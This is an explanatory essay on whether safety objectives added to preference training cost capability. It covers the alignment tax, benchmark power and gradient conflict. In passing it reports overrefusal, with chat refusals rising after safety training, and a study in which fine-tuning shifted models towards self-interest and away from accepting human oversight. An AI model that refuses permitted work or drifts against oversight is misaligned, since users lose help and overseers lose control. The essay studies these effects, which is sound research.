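# Whether adding safety objectives to preference training has hidden costs

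## Preference training and the ways a safety objective is added to it

Preference training is the stage in building a language model when developers train it to produce outputs that people, or an AI judge, prefer. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Learning to predict text well does not by itself make a model a good assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-3 and a preference-trained version of it were asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog. GPT-3 responded with three more story ideas, while the preference-trained version wrote the story.

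Developers usually want a model to be helpful but also to decline dangerous requests and avoid abusive text, so they add an auxiliary safety objective to its training. The primary objective is the loss or reward that training would optimise without this addition. Many papers report that the addition reduces capability little or not at all. To judge these reports, readers need to know what safety objective the developers added and what primary objective they added it to.

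### From preferences to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues called their models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, on which the team fine-tuned GPT-3. Labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks up into preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. From the pairs the team trained a reward model, a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

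$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and if one leads by 2, its chance is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. Those choices are noisy, since InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on only about 73 per cent of comparisons.

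Reinforcement learning then changes the language model itself, so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally a copy from the start of the stage. The divergence is the average, over answers sampled from $\pi_\theta$, of the log ratio of each answer's probability under $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The KL penalty is used because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the model in training may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. $\beta$ needs tuning. InstructGPT used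 0.02, and human ratings were poor at both 0 and 2.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the new probability to the old, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley–Terry uses only differences between two answers to one prompt, the extra term cancels. What is left is a loss on the language model directly:

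$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss compares how much more probable training has made each answer than it was under the reference model, and it falls as the preferred answer's gain increases relative to the rejected answer's. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model still orders wrongly. The formula has no explicit KL penalty, but the reference model and $\beta$ impose one implicitly.

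Training practice has changed since these papers. By 2025, developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, commonly used supervised examples followed by reinforcement learning in which a simple program computes the reward, for instance by checking the final answer (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*). However, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still treats preference training as a standard approach to aligning language models.

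### Adding the safety objective

The simplest addition is a weighted term. A second model scores each answer for harmfulness, and the developer subtracts a multiple of that score from the reward:

$$R_\nu(x,y) = R(x,y) - \nu\, C(x,y)$$

A safety objective can be added to the reward, which becomes helpfulness minus $\nu$ times harm, or to the loss, by adding $\nu$ times a safety loss to the primary one. Combining objectives in a fixed weighted sum is called scalarization, and the developer has to choose the weight. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained models with seven values of $\nu$ between 0.01 and 100, and found that both ends of that range sacrificed one goal for the other.

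Those runs were baselines for a different design, in which safety enters as a constraint. The developer states how much harm is tolerable and lets the training find the weight. Dai and colleagues first had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The safe-or-unsafe mark does real work. Pairwise comparisons fix only differences between scores, so a harm score learned from them alone would have no zero point, and nobody could say where "too harmful" begins. The cost model $C$ therefore learns from the rankings and from the marks together, with harmful answers pushed above zero and harmless ones below. The training problem becomes

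$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

or: make the answers as helpful as possible while keeping their average harm score at or below $-d$. To solve it, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which acts as an adjustable weight on the constraint:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d\big)\Big]$$

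Training alternates between updating the language model and updating $\lambda$. While average harm exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ grows and safety gets more weight; once the model is within the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks. If $\lambda$ is held fixed, the method reduces to the weighted sum. The implementation also divides the whole loss by $1+\lambda$, so the weights on helpfulness and safety sum to 1. Helpfulness gets half of the weight at $\lambda = 1$ and a fifth at $\lambda = 4$. The developer chooses the limit, along with a starting value and a learning rate for $\lambda$. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in the first of three rounds and at −3 in the other two.

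Dai and colleagues first required every answer to be harmless, but dropped this as too hard to enforce by reinforcement learning and constrained the average instead. A model can meet that constraint while some of its answers score far on the harmful side of zero. The method also offers no formal guarantee of how likely the finished model is to satisfy this constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to provide a probabilistic guarantee. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, adds that Lagrangian methods in general often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly.

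Starting from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, three rounds of training cut the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also rated the final model 364 points more helpful on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. This comparison does not show whether the constraint reduced helpfulness, because Alpaca-7B had had no preference training and the gain therefore combines the effects of the reward and the constraint. The proper control is a model trained on the reward alone, and the run with $\nu = 0.01$ comes close to that. Dai and colleagues also judged answers to selected prompts, many of them about safety, instead of running traditional benchmarks, so they could have missed a loss in arithmetic or translation.

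A developer can also leave the training algorithm alone and change the data. Put safety pairs in with the helpfulness pairs, and for a share $\rho$ of safety pairs the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{helpful pairs}} + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety pairs}}$$

which is a weighted sum again, with the mixing ratio as the weight. There is a second choice here that is easier to overlook, namely what labellers should do when the helpful answer is the harmful one. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first when producing training data, though in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Dai and colleagues tried the extreme case of mixing, in which crowdworkers gave each pair one overall preference that covered both criteria. Agreement between workers dropped to 61.65 per cent, from 69.00 for helpfulness and 66.53 for safety when they judged the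 two apart. The resulting model became notably more helpful but gained much less in harmlessness than the constrained one.

Another approach allows only certain changes to the model's parameters during training. The developer must choose what to protect and how tightly. Some restrictions limit the size of an update. Safe RLHF inherits one from its reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which calculates the ratio of each token's probability to its probability before the update. Once that ratio has moved more than 10 per cent in the direction the training favours, moving it further brings no gain. This limits one update at a time, so many small updates can still change a model substantially. Other restrictions limit the direction of an update. Gradient projection, for example, removes the part of the safety update that would disturb another objective.

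Finally, safety training can be a separate later stage, in which the developer takes a model that has finished another kind of training and minimises a safety loss from there. The developer chooses the order of the stages, the length of the last one, and what, if anything, from the earlier stages still applies. A KL penalty does not necessarily keep the model close to its earlier versions, because it measures distance only from the reference model the developer picks. In Safe RLHF, each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, so the penalty no longer counts drift from earlier rounds.

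An early example of a separate stage comes from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, at the AI company Anthropic. They wrote a prompt $C$ of fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and then fine-tuned the model to behave as if the prompt were always there:

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

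The loss is the divergence between the original model's predictions for a text $X$ with the prompt placed before it and the new model's predictions for $X$ without the prompt. This stage came after pretraining and used no preference pairs. It is relevant here because Askell and colleagues also looked for harmful side effects.

### The alignment tax

They called the cost an "alignment tax", meaning the capability lost because of alignment training. When the training concerns safety alone, the usual term is "safety tax". The phrase "alignment tax" is older than their paper. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, it first appears in a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky described the cost as time, proposing that a careful project would take at least 50 per cent or two years longer than a reckless one, whichever was less (Alignment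 Forum, *aligning adds time*).

Askell and colleagues instead measured lost performance, in models with up to 52 billion parameters. The prompt made the smaller models write worse code but improved the code written by the 13 and 52 billion parameter models. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, both the prompt and fine-tuning to imitate it lowered scores slightly at every model size, though changing the test's formatting affected scores much more. Askell and colleagues warned that heavier interventions might well reduce performance. These results are now old, and they concern a prompt and fine-tuning to imitate it, not preference training.

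A few months later, InstructGPT provided the first well-known figures for preference training itself. These also come from models long since superseded, but the pattern is instructive. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, first with a few worked examples in the prompt and then with none. The last column gives scores for models trained with an extra term, explained below.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After preference training | With the pretraining term |
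|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 / 64.30 | 51.95 / 43.68 | 69.93 / 59.85 |
| DROP, reasoning over paragraphs (F1) | 35.27 / 27.53 | 27.78 / 13.08 | 33.34 / 15.23 |
| HellaSwag, common sense (accuracy, %) | 79.1 / 78.1 | 75.9 / 74.3 | 82.0 / 80.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 / 38.92 | 26.58 / 24.16 | 36.76 / 34.28 |

The losses in the middle column are large. To repair them, Ouyang and colleagues added to the objective the term

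$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

which rewards the model for continuing to give high probability to ordinary pretraining text, with $\gamma = 27.8$. The repair was real but uneven. SQuADv2 recovered fully with worked examples and only partly without them; DROP without examples hardly recovered at all. Reinforcement learning may not be to blame for that last loss, since a model fine-tuned only on the contractors' example answers scored 15.79 there. A stronger KL penalty did not do the same job. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a coefficient a hundred times the usual one left the losses in place and cut the reward sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to the training prompts, whereas the added term exercises them on text of every kind.

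The added term protected capability rather than safety, and it seems to have made the large model less truthful in a way that the benchmarks it repaired did not show. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the model gave true answers 94 per cent of the time without the term and 61 per cent with it when the prompt combined sample questions with an instruction to answer only if certain. With the sample questions alone, the gap was small: 76 per cent without the term and 71 per cent with it.

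Neither paper compares preference training with and without an auxiliary safety objective, which is the comparison at issue here. When developers add such an objective and report that the model lost nothing, they may be right, or the model may have lost something that their evaluations could not detect, which would be a hidden tradeoff. The safety objective could also make the model better at other things.

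## What "costs nothing" claims, and how small a cost a test can detect

Suppose a developer trains a model twice, once with a safety objective and once without, and the two versions score 74.4 and 75.4 per cent on a test of arithmetic. Many papers would describe this result as little or no cost. That description could mean any of five things:

- There was no statistically significant drop. Chance alone could easily produce a gap this large. A real loss may still exist, and the smaller the test, the easier it is to miss.
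- Any drop lies within a stated margin. The developer names the largest acceptable loss, say two points, and the data rule out a larger one.
- The model is a Pareto improvement over a named baseline, meaning that it is better on at least one measure and worse on none. If the baseline is another safety-trained model, both may have lost capability compared with a model that had no safety training.
- There was no loss on the training objective. The primary loss or reward ends up where it would have been without the safety objective. Even then the answers can get worse, because reward models are imperfect.
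- There was no loss in any ability. Many readers will understand "costs nothing" this way. No finite set of tests can establish it, though one clear counterexample refutes it.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is a good example of a published claim. The team replaced 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The comparison model had the same amount of training on the standard data alone, which is the right control for this question. The paper gives four results under the heading "No evidence of capability degradation". The last column shows the range of true changes that the data leave plausible.

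| Test | Baseline score (%) | Change (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5 | +4.7 | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 23.4 | +7.1 | +4.8 to +9.4 |
| HMMT, competition mathematics | 66.2 | +4.8 | −1.1 to +10.7 |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | +1.2 | −3.5 to +5.9 |

The model improved on science and software, a stronger result than the heading states. On instruction following it showed no significant drop, but the data are compatible with a loss of 3.5 points, about a fifth of the baseline score. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent, and that the model did significantly worse on 3 of 53 alignment evaluations. It was therefore not a Pareto improvement over its baseline on everything they measured, although it came close on the capability tests.

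Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in the abstract of *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* than in the main text. They write in the abstract that their method improves safety "without sacrificing accuracy on general tasks", but in the main text they report "almost no performance degradation", with most drops within 1 per cent and the largest at 2.67. They also express their aim as a constraint that general performance may fall by no more than a small tolerance $\epsilon$. If they had fixed $\epsilon$ in advance and tested the drops against it, they could have claimed that the loss was within a stated margin. They list the drops without such a test, so their results support only the weaker claim that the measured losses were small.

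Other papers make more guarded claims. *ReSI* (2026) describes capabilities as "broadly retained" and reports that one of its four models lost more than the others. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) claims only that its method "appears to have a marginal effect on general capabilities".

### The argument in four premises

Someone who concludes that a safety objective was free usually relies on some or all of these premises. Each has an obvious objection.

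1. The model has room for both objectives. *Objection:* they may call for different answers to the same prompt, and extra capacity cannot reconcile those.
2. The objectives do not conflict during training, or the developer can remove the conflict. *Objection:* a method may remove it only for small steps and on the data that the developer sampled.
3. Benchmark scores did not fall. *Objection:* the benchmarks may have been too small to show the fall.
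4. The benchmarks cover what matters. *Objection:* ordinary harmless tasks rarely trigger a model's safety mechanisms, as *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) points out, so they miss what those mechanisms cost.

If a model has room for both objectives and they don't conflict, a safety objective could be added without reducing the model's other abilities. But a particular training run may still fail to find a model that does well on both. To check, a developer has to test the model, and the scores are only as informative as the choice of tests. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the fall in score on a chosen evaluation suite, so a model with a tax of zero could still have lost any amount of ability that the suite doesn't measure.

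The four capability tests in OpenAI's results did not show that refusals in everyday chat had nearly doubled. *Who Pays More for Safety?* uses harmless requests that look sensitive, because these engage the safety mechanisms and still have a helpful answer. Coverage is also limited because many tests have become too easy to show differences between good models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation research, cites a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading models' scores bunch together.

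### How large a loss a benchmark can show

The third premise is the easiest to check, because the size of a benchmark largely determines how small a loss it can show. A benchmark score is an estimate of how well a model would do on all questions of the same kind. It depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test and, if the model samples its answers, on which answers it happens to give. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation:

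$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For example, Niu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, a small model. Before their safety training, it scored about 75 per cent on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and about 64 per cent on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The standard errors are therefore 1.2 and 0.4 points.

A comparison involves two scores, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 1.7 points on GSM8K. By convention a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5 per cent of the time when the models are truly equal. A true loss of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this threshold only half the time, since the measured loss is as likely to be too small as too large. To pass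 it 80 per cent of the time, the true loss must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a test would find with that probability, is therefore

$$\delta_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference}}$$

The table gives the results in percentage points and adds HumanEval, a small programming test, assuming 50 per cent accuracy. The last column gives the results for a better method of comparison, explained below.

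| Benchmark | Questions | SE of one score | Detectable loss, independent runs | Detectable loss, paired by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 | 15.5 | 6.9 |

If a safety objective truly lowers a model's GSM8K score by one point, two independent runs will show a significant difference only about 9 per cent of the time. Checking only whether the score fell is no more reliable. *SAVeR²* (2026) presents a method for training reasoning models to be safe, and defines the safety tax as any drop in reasoning performance relative to the original model, however small. This is a reasonable definition of the true loss, but it is unreliable when applied to measured scores. A model with no true loss would show a drop about half the time, and a model that had truly lost one point on GSM8K would show no drop more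 than a quarter of the time.

#### Comparing answers question by question

Developers normally give both models the same questions, and the same questions tend to be hard for both. If a test happens to contain unusually difficult questions, both scores fall and the difference between them hardly changes. Treating the scores as independent therefore makes the comparison look noisier than it is.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use this fact to test whether cheaper-to-run versions of a model have lost accuracy. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Only the flips matter: questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the standard error of the difference is

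$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{flip}}}{n}}$$

where $p_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of questions whose result changes. If 10 per cent of the results on GSM8K change, that is about 132 flips and a standard error of 0.87 points. The detectable loss falls to 2.4 points. Suppose 77 of the 132 flips are losses and 55 are gains. The score has dropped by 1.7 points, about one standard error in the unpaired comparison, which nobody would call significant. Counted as flips, the same data give a probability of only about 3 per cent that equally good models would produce so many losses.

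The assumed 10 per cent comes from research on compression, which makes models cheaper to run by storing their weights less precisely. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models and found median flip rates of 7.7 per cent on GSM8K and 14 per cent on MMLU. Safety training might well change more answers than compression does, because it is meant to change a model's behaviour. With a flip rate of 20 per cent, the smallest detectable loss on GSM8K would be 3.4 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about as large as the standard error of a single score. By that rule, the smallest detectable loss on GSM8K would be 3.3 points, though Wang expects less noise between closely related models, such as two versions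 that differ only in a safety objective.

Developers can reduce the noise further by sampling several answers to each question and averaging, which removes variation in the answers but not in the choice of questions. On HumanEval, Wang estimates that a measured gap between typical models must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging, and only 2 to 4 points with both. The true gap must be larger than these thresholds for a test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Lowering the sampling temperature so that the model gives nearly the same answer every time is a poor substitute, because Miller shows that it can turn variation in the answers into variation between questions, which averaging cannot remove.

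#### Errors that the simple formula leaves out

The formula assumes that questions are independent, which is not always true. DROP, on which InstructGPT lost much of its score, has many questions about each passage, so a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. Miller analysed results on 9,622 DROP questions in 588 groups and found a standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. The smallest loss the test can detect grows by the same factor, about three.

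Small rounding errors in the hardware can also change some of a model's answers from one run to the next, even with the temperature set to zero. Kübler and colleagues cite work in which the accuracy of reasoning models varied by up to 9 per cent under changes that should have made no difference. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, therefore begins by comparing two samples from the same model. The difference should be zero, so any difference measured is noise. Kaplan also cites a finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If so, the true standard errors, and the losses that a test could miss, are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

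Training itself is another source of error. The calculations so far compare two finished models, but a claim about a safety objective is about what happens when developers train with it, and another run with different settings would produce a different model. Researchers often measure this variation by repeating a run with new random seeds, but Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, found that seeds can account for only a small part of it. Using translation models, they simulated a common way of choosing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The method is to try three values, each ten times the last, and keep the best. They repeated this search with nine different starting values, and the standard deviation of the best result across searches was 6 to 7 times the standard deviation across seeds.

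The ratio may be different for preference training, but anyone who tunes this coarsely and takes error bars from seeds alone could conclude that a safety objective doesn't hurt performance when a lucky learning rate has hidden the drop. Tuning the safety-trained model carefully and its baseline hardly at all also biases the comparison, because the extra tuning can offset a real drop in performance.

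Few papers report enough for a reader to make these corrections. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, notes that the methods are decades old but that researchers lacked a convenient implementation.

### Showing that a loss is small

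A non-significant result does not establish that two models are equal. A benchmark with ten questions would find almost no model significantly worse than another. To show that a loss is small, a developer has to reverse the usual procedure by assuming that the loss is at least some margin $m$ and checking whether the data contradict this. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of $m$ or more and the other to rule out a gain of $m$ or more. Both succeed, making the models equivalent within the margin, exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies wholly between $-m$ and $+m$.

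A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well language models solve the same kinds of puzzle in English and in Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. Twelve models passed the equivalence test, and four of them also showed a significant difference between the languages, of at most 4.8 points. Similarly, a drop of half a point after adding safety objectives can be significant on a large benchmark but too small to matter, and a severe drop can go undetected if the benchmark is small.

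For a claim of no cost, only the test against a loss is necessary, since nobody objects to a gain. If the true difference is zero, the number of questions needed for an 80 per cent chance of success is

$$n = \frac{(1.64 + 0.84)^2\, p_{\text{flip}}}{m^2}$$

With Singh's median flip rates, ruling out a loss of two points takes 1,184 questions on GSM8K and 2,164 on MMLU, and both benchmarks are large enough. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the requirements to about 4,700 and 8,700, which makes GSM8K far too small. Any true loss also raises the requirements, because it leaves a smaller gap to the margin. Showing full equivalence requires both one-sided tests to succeed, and the original sample sizes give only a 60 per cent chance of that, although Singh presents them as sufficient. An 80 per cent chance at the two-point margin takes about 1,640 questions on GSM8K, more than it has,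 and 3,000 on MMLU.

A developer has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always find one wide enough. Singh examined 16 published claims that compressed models were equivalent to the originals, and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance. Work on safety can have the same weakness. *Bioalignment* (2026) reports fine-tuning meant to improve models' disposition towards biological systems. Because all benchmarks were "well within ±2.5% of baseline", it infers that capabilities did not degrade. But one model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, fell from 75.3 to 72.9 per cent. This drop is just inside the band if measured in percentage points (2.4), but outside it if measured as a share of the baseline score (3.2 per cent). Even in points, the confidence interval would almost certainly extend past 2.5, so the result would fail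 an equivalence test with this margin.

Published confidence intervals let readers apply their own margin for an acceptable loss. Jagadeesh and colleagues' interval for GPQA Diamond starts at +2.2, so it rules out any loss on questions of that kind. Their interval for instruction following rules out only losses greater than 3.5 points. Whether that is precise enough depends on what the model is for.

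### Many benchmarks at once

Developers usually report several benchmarks, and each one they add makes a false positive more likely. If a safety objective changes nothing and a developer tests 20 independent benchmarks at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one significant result is 64 per cent. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. Jagadeesh and colleagues corrected the results of their 53 alignment evaluations with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones.

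Such corrections protect against false claims of a difference, so they are appropriate for claims that a method improves safety. But they make false claims of no loss more likely, because a stricter threshold makes a real loss harder to detect. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With 20 benchmarks, it raises the smallest detectable loss on GSM8K from 2.4 to 3.4 points, even with pairing. A paper could then truthfully report no significant drop partly because it applied the correction.

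Equivalence tests do not have this problem. A developer can claim that no benchmark fell by more than the margin only if every test succeeds, and this requirement is strict enough without a correction for multiple tests. But it also makes the claim hard to support. If each of seven independent tests has an 80 per cent chance of success, all seven succeed only 21 per cent of the time, even when the safety objective does not lower any benchmark score.

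Pooling the benchmarks gives more precision. Kübler and colleagues describe three ways to combine results into one decision, and could attribute accuracy drops as small as 0.3 per cent to real degradation. With a flip rate of 10 per cent, a drop that small needs about 30,000 questions to be significant in a one-sided test. Small changes in the same direction can also be informative together, even when no single one is. *ReSI* reports that scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell by between 1.31 and 2.07 points on all four models. These results come from single runs, but if the true changes were zero and the results independent, all four scores would fall only one time in 16.

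Pooling scores can hide losses because gains cancel them out. If six abilities improve by one point each and a seventh drops by six, the average does not change. Kaplan found this when testing whether fine-tuning had changed models' dispositions. In a preliminary run over seven dimensions, the overall score stayed the same, but self-interest and acceptance of human oversight clearly shifted. Because he had picked out these two after seeing the results, Kaplan wrote new questions for them before measuring again, and the shift towards self-interest appeared on the new questions too.

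Cancellation also happens within a single benchmark. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these it got different questions right. The most extreme case was one MMLU subject on which 17 per cent of answers went from right to wrong and another 17 per cent from wrong to right. These changes do not in themselves make the model worse, and many are the kind of noise that appears when a model is compared with itself. But if the losses are concentrated in one type of question, users who ask that type will notice a decline that the total score does not show. Developers can check for this by publishing the result on each question, but these results were not published for the tests that any of the 16 claims in Singh's audit relied on.

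### Comparing models that are equally safe

Any safety objective will barely reduce a model's capability if the developer gives it almost no weight, so a capability score means little without the level of safety achieved. Niu and colleagues compared three versions of the same safety training. With no restriction on the updates, the model became much safer but lost a good deal of general capability. With a KL penalty, it kept its capability, which would look like success on capability scores alone, but it gained much less safety. Their own method, which restricts the direction of the updates, did well on both.

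The same difficulty arises whenever one method gives a safer model and the other a more capable one. If one model refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests and scores 70 on a benchmark, and another refuses 80 per cent and scores 73, neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. To compare the methods, a developer has to train several models with each, using different weights on safety, and compare capability at the same level of safety. Dai and colleagues trained such a series for the weighted sum, in seven runs with different values of $\nu$.

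This also gives a more exact meaning to the cost of safety. For a required level of safety $s$, it is

$$\text{cost}(s) = \max_{\theta}\, \mathrm{Cap}(\theta) \;-\; \max_{\theta:\; \mathrm{Safe}(\theta) \ge s} \mathrm{Cap}(\theta)$$

where both maxima are over models that the developer could train with the available resources. The cost cannot be negative, since leaving out the unsafe models cannot improve the best one. When a safety objective raises a benchmark score, as it did in the OpenAI experiment, the baseline was not the most capable model on that benchmark that the developers could have trained.

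## Gradient conflict between safety and helpfulness

People who claim that a safety objective has no downside often assume that it does not conflict with the primary objective during training. Researchers usually check this by comparing the gradients of the two losses. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Training lowers a loss by moving the parameters a small step in the direction opposite its gradient.

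Call the primary loss $L_1$ and the safety loss $L_2$, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be their gradients at the current parameters $\theta$. A step of size $\eta$ on the safety loss alone moves the parameters to $\theta - \eta g_2$. If the step is small, the primary loss changes by

$$L_1(\theta - \eta g_2) - L_1(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$$

The dot product $g_1 \cdot g_2$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, the safety step also lowers the primary loss. If it is negative, the safety step raises the primary loss, and the gradients conflict. A dot product is the same in either order, so a step on the primary loss would then raise the safety loss too. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approximation to explain how training a model on one language can make it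 worse in another.

The dot product also equals the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Gradients therefore conflict when the cosine is negative, meaning the angle is more than 90 degrees. Many papers report only the cosine, which omits the gradients' lengths.

### What a conflict does to training

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.5, 1)$. The dot product is −0.5 and the cosine is −0.45, so the gradients conflict, and a step on the safety loss alone would raise the primary loss by $0.5\eta$. But a developer who adds a safety objective usually minimises the sum of the two losses. The gradient of the sum is $(0.5, 1)$, and a step on it lowers the primary loss by $0.5\eta$ and the safety loss by $0.75\eta$, even though the two gradients conflict.

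If the developer multiplies the safety loss by ten, the safety gradient becomes $(-5, 10)$. The sum is then $(-4, 10)$, and a step on it raises the primary loss by $4\eta$. The cosine has not changed, so the harm comes from the difference in size between the two gradients. In this example, any weight between 0.4 and 2 on the original safety loss would lower both losses. A weight that lowers both losses exists for every pair of gradients unless they point in exactly opposite directions.

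Even a rise in the primary loss may not last. The gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$ are what one gets at the point $x = 1$, $y = 1.5$ from the losses

$$L_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2, \qquad L_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(y - \tfrac{x}{2}\right)^2$$

Both losses are zero at $x = y = 0$, so the same parameters are best for both and there is no tradeoff at the end of training. Multiplying the safety loss by ten does not change this. Training on the sum first raises the primary loss, then lowers it to zero.

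Conversely, gradients can agree at the start of training even when no solution minimises both losses. Suppose a single parameter $z$ starts at 10, with a primary loss of $z^2$ and a safety loss of $(z-1)^2$. A developer who measured the gradients at the start would find a cosine similarity of exactly 1. The gradients conflict once $z$ falls below 1, because the primary loss is lowest at $z=0$ and the safety loss is lowest at $z=1$.

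The formula also assumes a small step. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where it is high, the gradient computed at the starting point soon becomes inaccurate. In the two-parameter example, a step of size 3 on the sum raises the safety loss from 0.5 to 0.78, though the formula predicts a fall.

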